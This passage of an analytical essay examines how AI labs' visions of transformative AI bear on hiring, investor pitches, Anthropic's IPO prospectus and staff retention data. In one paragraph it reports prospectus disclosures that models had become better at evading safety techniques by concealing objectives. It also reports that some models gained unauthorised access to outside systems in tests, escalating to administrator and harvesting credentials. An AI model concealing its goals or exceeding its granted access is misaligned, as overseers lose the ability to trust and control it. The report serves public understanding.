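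Barkett argues that a chief executive's essay can do the same for a company, which lacks a government's democratic accountability. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording, framing and omissions make an arrangement of power seem natural. Barkett read each essay separately and then compared them. Competitors have reasons to present themselves differently, so anything their essays share might come from the position both companies are in.

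Barkett identifies four rhetorical moves that both essays share. In one, self-exemption, the writer denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Amodei objected to AI leaders who sound "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" before predicting the doubled lifespan. Another move, teleological naturalization, is to present AGI as the natural next step in history. Altman traced a path from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and summed up decades of disputed research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".

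Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a problem and immediately fitting it into the optimistic story. Altman conceded that AI would change jobs, then wrote that he had no fear of people running out of things to do. He added that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Finally, implicit indispensability means portraying the writer's company as essential to the future without presenting it as a business. Amodei said little about Anthropic, but he described benefits that depend on somebody building the kind of AI that Anthropic builds. Both men also used "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes their own company.

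Barkett's criticism of Amodei's preface seems too harsh. Barkett rejects the defense that careful writers always hedge before they make a bold claim, arguing that real hedging narrows the claims that follow and that the preface doesn't narrow Amodei's. But Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the need for data, and used them to reject the idea that AI would transform the world within days. Without those limits, he would presumably have made larger claims.

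Barkett's explanation for the similarity is also open to doubt. Amodei was a senior executive at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, so he and Altman had years to pick up each other's ways of talking about AI. The study has no comparison essay by an optimist who doesn't run a lab. Such a writer might well use the first three moves, since only the last depends on having a company to promote. Barkett leaves Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to later research.

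The method's biggest limitation, which Barkett acknowledges, is that it doesn't show how readers respond. The essays may have persuaded thousands of engineers to apply for jobs, or the engineers may have found them embarrassing. Close reading can establish what a lab offered its audience, but finding out whether anyone accepted it requires other evidence.

One passage in Amodei's essay bears directly on recruitment. He wrote that the development of AI and many of its benefits seem "inevitable", but that the risks are not predetermined and "our actions can greatly change their likelihood". Readers can therefore believe both that the technology is certain to come and that their own work on its dangers could be decisive.

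### Promises that people can check

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype", meaning hype built on promises that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined time. Nobody can test these promises in the present, so the excitement can last for years. Ordinary hype creates a brief sense of opportunity and usually ends in disappointment when the product falls short. The argument rests on disagreement about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and what it would be worth, and on uncertainty about its effects on the economy, governments and human survival.

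Vagueness protects companies that promise AGI, because they can change the definition or the date. A company that promises a new kind of insulin is in trouble if the insulin doesn't work. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this vagueness suits venture capitalists, who fund unprofitable young companies in the hope of enormous returns. Investors can also present an extreme risk as a moral duty when the project they back claims to protect humanity.

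Altman forecast that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days," though he added that it might take longer. Futurism suggested that the phrase could mean anything from 2,000 to 8,000 days, which would put the date between March 2030 and August 2046.

Amodei was more specific. He defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. By then he expected powerful AI within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His earliest date had therefore slipped by about a year, which readers could see because he had kept the same definition.

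AI has already met the test that probably sounded most far-fetched in 2024. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

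Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

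AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much less favorable assessment. In August it counted only one of five settled forecasts as correct. Three of the four misses came from heads of labs: Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. The site and Todd can both be right, because the site chooses the most prominent predictions and fails any that miss their deadline, while Todd looked at how late they were. Axios reported that by January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, so Amodei's forecast came true at his own company soon after the deadline, though not necessarily elsewhere.

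People outside the labs have shown that even a story about superintelligence can be specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario *AI 2027*, which contains many dated and numerical predictions. They found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Writers can therefore choose to make their claims about AGI checkable by including a date and a test.

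The essays' main promises, along with Altman's missed forecast about agents, now stand as follows.

| Promise | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves unsolved theorems | Amodei | Came true |
| AI writes difficult software | Amodei | Largely came true |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Altman | Missed the deadline, by AI Forecast Ledger's count |
| AI outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Amodei | Testable; Amodei expected it by about 2027 |
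| Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Altman | Too early to test before 2030 |
| 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years | Amodei | Untestable until years after powerful AI arrives |
| A fixed climate, a space colony and all of physics | Altman | No date |
| Lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy | Amodei | No date; events could refute it but never confirm it |

The deep hype critique is wrong about many claims about AI's capabilities, but still largely right about claims that AI will benefit people, which are probably the ones that inspire people most. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, so proofs alone do not show that it has arrived.

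Success in mathematics may also make the other promises seem more certain than they are. An AI system can work on a theorem without a laboratory, patients or new data. In biology, Amodei's essay lists slow experiments and poor data as the main obstacles, so the Navier–Stokes proof does not show that a cure for cancer is near.

People deciding whether to join or fund an AI lab can now judge the technology by its results. They need the lab's vision mainly to understand what benefits are supposed to follow.

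### Careers pages and job advertisements

The labs' job advertisements are much more modest than the essays. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's standard advertisement opened by describing its mission as creating reliable, interpretable and steerable AI systems. OpenAI told applicants it was dedicated to making general-purpose AI benefit all of humanity and wanted to deploy its systems safely. Google DeepMind told them that AI could be one of humanity's most useful inventions. xAI said it aimed to understand the universe, and promoted its small, highly motivated team of engineers. None of these standard advertisements promised longer lives or gave a date for AGI.

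The advertisements repeat the missions but leave out the essays' boldest predictions. One reason may be that applicants have already heard them. Anthropic used part of its advertisement to explain that it works as a single team on a few large research efforts, because it values impact more than small, specialised puzzles. In terms of the joining condition, an essay raises the value a reader places on the mission, while an advertisement like this tries to raise the reader's estimate of how much their work would contribute to it. Anthropic also offered competitive pay in the advertisement and said it would match some donations of equity to charity, which appealed to both idealism and financial interest.

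Readers cannot tell from these texts which part made anyone apply. A lab could find out fairly easily by leaving the mission out of a random half of its job advertisements and comparing the people who responded.

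## What investors are told

OpenAI limited its investors' profits when it created its for-profit arm in March 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so investors could infer from it how large OpenAI thought its profits might be.

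OpenAI warned investors that they could lose all their money, that the company might never make a profit, and that its duty to the Charter came first. It said they would be wise to see an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This warning probably put off some investors and protected OpenAI from complaints by the others. But OpenAI was also suggesting that a small research lab might build something powerful enough to make money obsolete, which must have excited some investors.

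Later investors set conditions on their money rather than treating it as a donation. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI failed to restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reserved the right to reduce its own investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and the caps on profits were removed. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, puts the total invested in OpenAI at more than $180 billion.

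### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and gained rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI wanted to keep the most powerful systems under the non-profit's control, but the clause also gave the two companies opposing interests, because a declaration of AGI would benefit OpenAI and hurt its largest backer. The later definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits protected Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and could not meet it soon.

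Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in October 2025, requiring an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models that came after AGI. OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed that condition, so the payments run until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves, up to a fixed total.

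Each revision reduced AGI's effect on who gets paid. The negotiations suggest that both companies took the idea seriously, since Microsoft would have had little reason to bargain for rights to whatever came after AGI if it had considered AGI a fantasy. Both companies probably decided that billions of dollars should not depend on a term with no agreed meaning, especially once AGI no longer seemed remote.

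### Money before products

In early 2023, Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost about $1 billion to develop over 18 months. In its fundraising presentation, which the news site TechCrunch obtained that April, Anthropic said such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It believed that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

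An investor who believed this had a good reason to invest at once, but the same belief gives a lab a reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut their precautions because only one of them can win. Anthropic was describing a real race with few winners that would be decided within about three years. Hurrying fits poorly with the caution on which the company was founded, although Anthropic could reply that a careful lab has to be among the winners to do any good.

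It is too early to check the prediction fully. Anthropic and OpenAI both trained leading models in 2025 and 2026 and remain near the front. But Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, so leads have not been secure even among the top companies.

Safe Superintelligence gave investors much less to examine. About three months after its launch, when it had roughly ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no revenue and did not intend to sell anything before it built superintelligence. Its founders presented this as an advantage that would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

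Investors in Sutskever's company were backing his record as a researcher as well as his vision, so its fundraising doesn't show that a vision can raise money by itself. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. Its public aim was AI that people could understand and adapt to their own needs, which is far more modest than superintelligence. Investors were apparently willing to put billions into companies led by well-known people from OpenAI, with or without a promise to transform civilisation. The grander vision may help explain why they valued Sutskever's company at $32 billion and Murati's at $12 billion, but two cases are too few to be sure.

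### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026. In September, before anyone outside had seen it, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) wondered how the lawyers would word the possible end of civilisation as a risk to shareholders. By the end of that month Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, could report that a leaked draft included the fear that AI might end humanity. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

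In the version of its prospectus published on 26 October, Anthropic used most of the cover to describe its purpose and what it called its "novel" governance. Some analysts had expected this governance to hurt the share price. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), the company's duty to balance shareholders' interests against humanity's could lead some investors to discount the shares. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 in June, but thought the prospectus could lower the score to as little as 5.5 or raise it to 8.5 at most.

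The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus take up more than 90 pages. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Length alone is weak evidence of candour, since the risk factors for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker with no extinction risk to disclose, run to 50,400 words.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It also doubted that the whole insurance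 industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Mills writes that Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This disclosure is more useful to an investor than the warning about humanity because it describes a specific failure that could recur and lead to a lawsuit.

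Anthropic described AI that helps build better AI as both a plan and a danger. On Mowshowitz's reading, such AI is the core of its business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. But it warned that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could spoil that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic also admitted that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

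Anthropic has told its shareholders, in a document it can be sued over, that its commercial survival depends on automating its research. An employee who thinks the company is automating too quickly therefore has a difficult case to make.

The prospectus also shows how a vision can turn into obligations, as Van Lente's theory predicts. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, only $10 billion less than it had raised in its whole history. But it had promised to spend far more on computing power and infrastructure. Mills put these commitments at $750 billion in October, and Inquisitr put them at $900 billion in November, with more than $70 billion due within a year. The larger figure is about eleven times Anthropic's annualized revenue as of October.

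Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. A lab in this position can delay a model for some weeks, but a slowdown of several years would endanger the company unless it could renegotiate. Anthropic has reason to buy computing early, since it previously underestimated how much it would need. Still, each new contract makes it more expensive to slow down later if the company decides the technology is moving too fast.

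In its prospectus, Anthropic also presents safety as a selling point, telling investors that it helps attract business customers, who want AI they can rely on. According to Anthropic's website for the offering, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. If safe products sell better, profit-seeking shareholders should support at least some safety work. They may not support precautions against rare disasters, which cost money and don't improve customers' daily experience.

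Like almost every technology company, Anthropic also warned that it depends on its people. It went further than most and listed Amodei's reputation as a risk, which Nolan ranked among the five most striking. A chief executive's public statements about miracles or catastrophe, or a researcher's resignation over safety, can therefore affect the share price.

### The roadshow and the share sale

A company about to go public presents itself to potential investors in a series of meetings and videos called a roadshow. Anthropic began its roadshow on 10 November and raised the number of shares and their price before the sale eight days later (Anthropic, 2026).

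| | Plan on 10 November | Result on 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the main offering | 825 million | 980 million |
| Sold by Anthropic itself | 801 million | 956 million |
| Sold by existing holders | 24 million | 24 million |
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 |
| Value of the main offering | $58 billion to $64 billion | $81 billion |
| Extra shares the banks could buy | 124 million | 147 million |

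The extra shares brought the total to about $93.5 billion. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. The existing holders who sold were the seven co-founders, who each sold nearly 3.4 million shares, Inquisitr reported. Each made about $280 million, a small part of what they own. Almost all the money went to the company.

Amodei's phrase "age of miracles" comes from the roadshow video, although *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) had already linked it to the company in October. *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) gives a longer extract. Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In another recent video he was less sure, and mentioned five, ten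 or fifteen years.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", which is financial slang for praising an investment you own. A roadshow consists mostly of such praise. He expected then that he and Anthropic would keep talking mostly about risks, but selling shares evidently required a different balance. He still told investors in the same video that Anthropic had to manage the dangers carefully.

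Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, thinks the labs' talk of curing diseases is marketing meant to hide their real goal of replacing humanity with something "posthuman". The evidence for this is weak. Torres relies partly on a passage about people's control over their own bodies in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published openly. A simpler explanation is that labs talk about cures because almost everybody wants them.

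Most of the roadshow was more ordinary, and Anthropic apparently did not expect visions of transformative AI to win over investors on their own. The eleven chapters include ones on the product, computing power, business strategy and the financial model. Three are about customers: the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. Frontier research and safety share a single chapter.

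### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026, a few weeks before its shares began trading. It described its mission as making life multiplanetary and understanding the true nature of the universe, which includes xAI's stated purpose. SpaceX estimated its addressable market at $28.5 trillion, more than 90% of it in AI. One of Musk's share awards depends partly on whether SpaceX establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. Fear of lawsuits clearly does not stop a company from stating far-fetched ambitions, provided it presents them as ambitions.

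Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to list such existential dangers in an IPO. If so, SpaceX did not go as far, although xAI, which it owns, builds the same kind of technology and rents computing power to Anthropic. The same law applies to both companies, so the difference probably comes from Anthropic's past statements. Anthropic had warned the public about catastrophe for five years, and shareholders who lost money would have had a strong case against it if its prospectus had left out that risk.

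OpenAI has published no comparable document. In June it said that it had submitted a confidential draft, and that it was announcing this because it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). It had not settled on a date and saw some advantages in staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company can keep such a draft secret until shortly before its roadshow. Axios had expected OpenAI to publish by the time Anthropic set its price, but in early December journalists were still getting OpenAI's revenue figures from unnamed sources.

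OpenAI's reasons for delaying its IPO changed over the summer. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman might hold out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, Altman said in an interview that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that he preferred to do the necessary safety work as a private company. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) summarises the interview.

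Both reasons could be true. Garfinkle thought the safety fears were valid but wondered whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present problems. One of OpenAI's present problems became public in October, when a report that its revenue was much lower than people had believed sent AI shares down (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Altman presumably knew the real figure in September. A company with a vision this large can always give a serious reason for a decision that money might also explain, and outsiders usually cannot tell which reason decided it.

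### What legal liability changes

Investors can sue a company for leaving a risk out of its prospectus, but listing a risk that never occurs does the company almost no harm. American courts are also more lenient about a failed forecast if the company included specific warnings with it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to tone down promises and add more warnings.

In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders wrote that AI, "if managed well", could bring cures for major diseases "within reach", a claim nobody could sue over. Amodei made a much bolder claim in the video, which reached the same investors in the same month. He said these diseases would be gone in under ten years. Statements in a roadshow can lead to lawsuits too, but an opinion that begins with "I think" is hard to challenge if the speaker believes it.

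The State of AI, a website, argues that liability also changes the warnings. Talk of extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic and had even helped it, because it set the company apart as the responsible lab. In a prospectus, the same talk becomes a legal statement of what managers think could go wrong. This argument has some merit, but extinction may be the danger that deters investors least, because it would destroy their other investments too. Shareholders have more reason to worry about a smaller disaster that would ruin only Anthropic, since they could avoid that loss by investing elsewhere.

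Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus is too mild. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and always in the passive voice, as something that might happen rather than something the company might cause. He says it also treats controlling its models mostly as routine engineering and plays down how much profit it would give up for safety. He thinks this is because Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

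The journalists who found the warnings extraordinary were comparing Anthropic with other companies, whereas Mowshowitz was comparing it with what its own leaders say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A statement that AI "could pose" existential risks seems restrained next to that estimate.

Chakravorti, a business school dean, objects instead that Anthropic counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, and found that the prospectus neglects several of them. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, which is people's loss of ability when they let a machine do their work. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public. The proposal would give Chakravorti's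 own register a new use, but the criticism is fair, even if it applies to any prospectus. Anthropic wrote the 69,800 words for investors, which weakens the case for citing them as proof of its openness.

Chakravorti also noticed that Anthropic lists its public statements about the dangers of AI as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". The same risk applies to what staff say as well as to what Amodei says, which gives managers who read the disclosure a new reason to prefer that employees raise worries by phone rather than in writing.

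### Vision or revenue

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, about 1,200% more than a year earlier. In October, its run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose by $10 billion to about $81 billion, according to Inquisitr. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, mostly because the convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) it had sold to earlier investors had risen in value along with the company.

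OpenAI makes a good comparison because its vision is at least as grand. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's run-rate revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and 20% below what it had hoped for. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also connects the slowdown to OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had difficulty raising $20 billion from private investors, even after lowering its target, in the same season that Anthropic raised almost six times as much. Investors had heard similar stories about the future from both companies, and they preferred the one whose sales were growing.

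But revenue explains only part of the price. For someone who bought at $83 to earn 10% a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion in 2031. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, it would need a profit of about $97 billion. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $320 billion, which is four times its rate in October and slightly less than Google's parent company took in during 2024.

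A buyer could think this likely without believing in transformative AI, because Anthropic's revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year. The 30 cents is harder to assume, since Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, and competition could keep it low. Belief in transformative AI may matter here, because an investor who expects AI to take over a large share of all paid labour will be more confident that Anthropic can keep growing and charge enough to make the purchase worthwhile.

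Some buyers didn't need either reason to invest. Funds that copy a stock index have to buy any large company that enters it. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft invested $26 billion, but they all sell chips or computing power that Anthropic uses. Part of that money will come back to them as revenue, so the investment is poor evidence of their views on humanity's future.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put Anthropic's value at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November, a figure that seems to include promised shares. That day Amodei told CNBC that AI progress was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after years at 60, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. Investors did not seem alarmed that the company might hold back. They may have trusted his judgement or read the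 prospectus, in which, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made clear that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

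## Data on who joins, leaves and stays

Investors can compare the labs by revenue. The closest equivalent for staff is how many people accept a lab's job offers, how many leave and where they go. The labs publish very little of this data, so most figures come from outside firms that collect online career profiles.

### Staff who stay two years

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there at the end of their second year. The retention rate was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

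SignalFire took these figures from LinkedIn profiles and looked at 2023 and 2024. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that the Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023. Fortune (2025) and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, later changed the number's meaning by describing it as the rate for people hired over the last two years, which would include people who had only just started.

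According to Pasricha, Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of the year in which it grew to 300, apparently 2023. If TechRepublic's dates are right, the 80% figure describes roughly 100 people, so Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is about two people and could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 13-point lead over OpenAI. But hardly any of Anthropic's 5,300 current employees were in that group.

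The other labs' figures have problems too. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI researchers from its other employees, so the 64% covers the whole company. It left out xAI because the company was too new. People who leave a job without starting another may not update their profiles, which makes retention look better than it is. Nolan writes that DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while it keeps paying them. A researcher waiting out that period may still look like an employee, and the rule discourages people from leaving.

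Anthropic's retention of 80% over two years means losing about 11% of staff a year, which is good but not extraordinary. SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. The comparison is rough, because new hires are usually more likely to leave than veterans and the Anthropic figure covers all kinds of staff. Still, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) lists Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping engineers, and Netflix and Apple do so without promising to transform society.

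SignalFire's 2026 report gives no new retention rates for the labs. Its main finding about them is that their mix of jobs is becoming more like that of other big technology companies. Recruiting and human resources account for 9.2% of staff at the six labs it studied, a higher share than at the large technology companies. That higher share doesn't mean the labs' visions have stopped attracting people, since any company growing this fast needs recruiters. In August, Fortune (2026) counted more than 500 open roles at Anthropic, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. A retention rate for people who joined a small research company by early 2023 is a poor guide to how long a salesperson hired in 2026 will stay.

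### Moves between labs

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

Part of this gap may reflect the companies' sizes. If SignalFire compared raw numbers of moves, the larger company would lose more people to the smaller one even if employees at both were equally keen to switch. OpenAI had 770 employees when Anthropic had 300, so equal keenness would produce about 2.6 moves to Anthropic for every move to OpenAI. Dividing 8 by 2.6 leaves a ratio of about 3 to 1, which is still a clear preference for Anthropic but a much smaller one.

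Zeki Data, a British data company, measured how many people each lab hired for every one who left. It used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's figures for a similar measure that covers engineers more broadly.

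| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff remaining after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64%, whole company | 2023–2024 |
| Engineers hired per departure (SignalFire) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17, all of Google | 2.07 | Published in 2025 |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | No figure given | 3 | 2025 |
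| Same measure, DeepMind only (Zeki) | – | – | About 12, falling to about 2 | – | Second quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2026 |

The two firms roughly agree about Meta, but their figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. Zeki's figure is more believable. Zeki also found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic lost about nine engineers in a year for every ten it had at the start. That is very hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own finding that 80% of staff stayed for two years.

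Fast growth alone can also produce a high ratio of hires to departures. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year. One grows by 152%, as Anthropic did, and the other by 27%, Zeki's figure for DeepMind. The first lab hires about 16 people for every one who leaves and the second hires fewer than 4, even though staff are equally likely to leave both.

But growth doesn't explain the whole difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. If both labs grew at their usual rates in 2025, Zeki's ratios imply that Anthropic lost the equivalent of about 7% of its staff at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21%. OpenAI's vision is at least as grand as Anthropic's, so a grand vision is not enough to keep people. Staff may have trusted Anthropic's vision more, or had other reasons to prefer working there.

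DeepMind's ratio fell from 12 to 2 although its stated mission hardly changed. The work did change. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research, reportedly holding back some papers for six months, and moved staff onto Google's Gemini models. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined an AI research lab were suddenly building products for Google. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left.

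Rivals were also offering more money. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's share was close to Anthropic's, so safety or a sense of mission was probably not the main attraction.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg set out to hire researchers from rival labs for Meta's new superintelligence lab. This came close to a natural experiment, a test created by events outside an experimenter's control. Meta suddenly raised the pay that some researchers could get elsewhere, while their own lab's mission stayed the same.

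*What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025) reported that several sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay packages at least as large. The biggest reported offer was from Meta to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, for $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputes that figure. Tulloch turned the offer down in August 2025, then joined Meta that October on terms neither side has published.

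Nobody outside the companies knows how many people Meta approached or how many refused. Acceptances become public when people start their new jobs, but refusals usually become public only if the researcher or the employer talks about them, and employers have good reason to mention staff who stayed. Amodei, for example, publicly praised Anthropic staff who had turned down Meta's money, but his praise doesn't show what share of the people approached refused.

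The available counts of researchers' moves are incomplete because they rely on press reports, which mostly cover well-known researchers. Keenable's *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers*, an automatically compiled ledger that nobody has independently checked, lists 19 researchers joining Meta and 7 leaving it for xAI, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Another version of the ledger, Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, lists 50 moves, 26 of them in June and July 2025. The most common move was from OpenAI to Meta, which 14 researchers made.

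The ledger's seven departures may include people who had worked at Meta for years, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for the recruiting drive. At least two of the summer's recruits had left for OpenAI by the end of August, within weeks of joining. By then, Meta had announced a hiring freeze in its AI division.

The 14 moves suggest that enough money could draw people away from a lab with a very ambitious vision. But Meta also offered an important role in a new lab with plenty of computing power, and Zuckerberg had his own vision, so pay may not have been the only attraction. The refusals are also hard to interpret. Ajay Agrawal, an economist who had spoken to some of the researchers involved, told MacLellan that many were betting that their shares in a younger company would be worth more than the offer. Others said they cared about the mission and believed their work could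 shape the future of civilisation. MacLellan contacted Tulloch and several others who had reportedly refused, but none agreed to talk.

Some rivals said they would not match Meta's offers, but they may not have relied on loyalty alone. Earlier in 2025, according to Nolan, OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and equity increases of $20 million or more, to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence.

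### When refusing a fortune pays

Anthropic's share price shows how refusing an enormous offer could make financial sense. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion on 3 March 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By the time of its $965 billion valuation in May 2026, a grant worth $1 million at the earlier price would have grown to

$1 million × 965 / 61.5 ≈ $15.7 million

This is before dilution, which reduces each holder's share of a company when it issues new shares. If Anthropic had increased its number of shares by 20% in between, the grant would have been worth about $13.1 million. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its public offering, the grant would be worth about $24 million before dilution.

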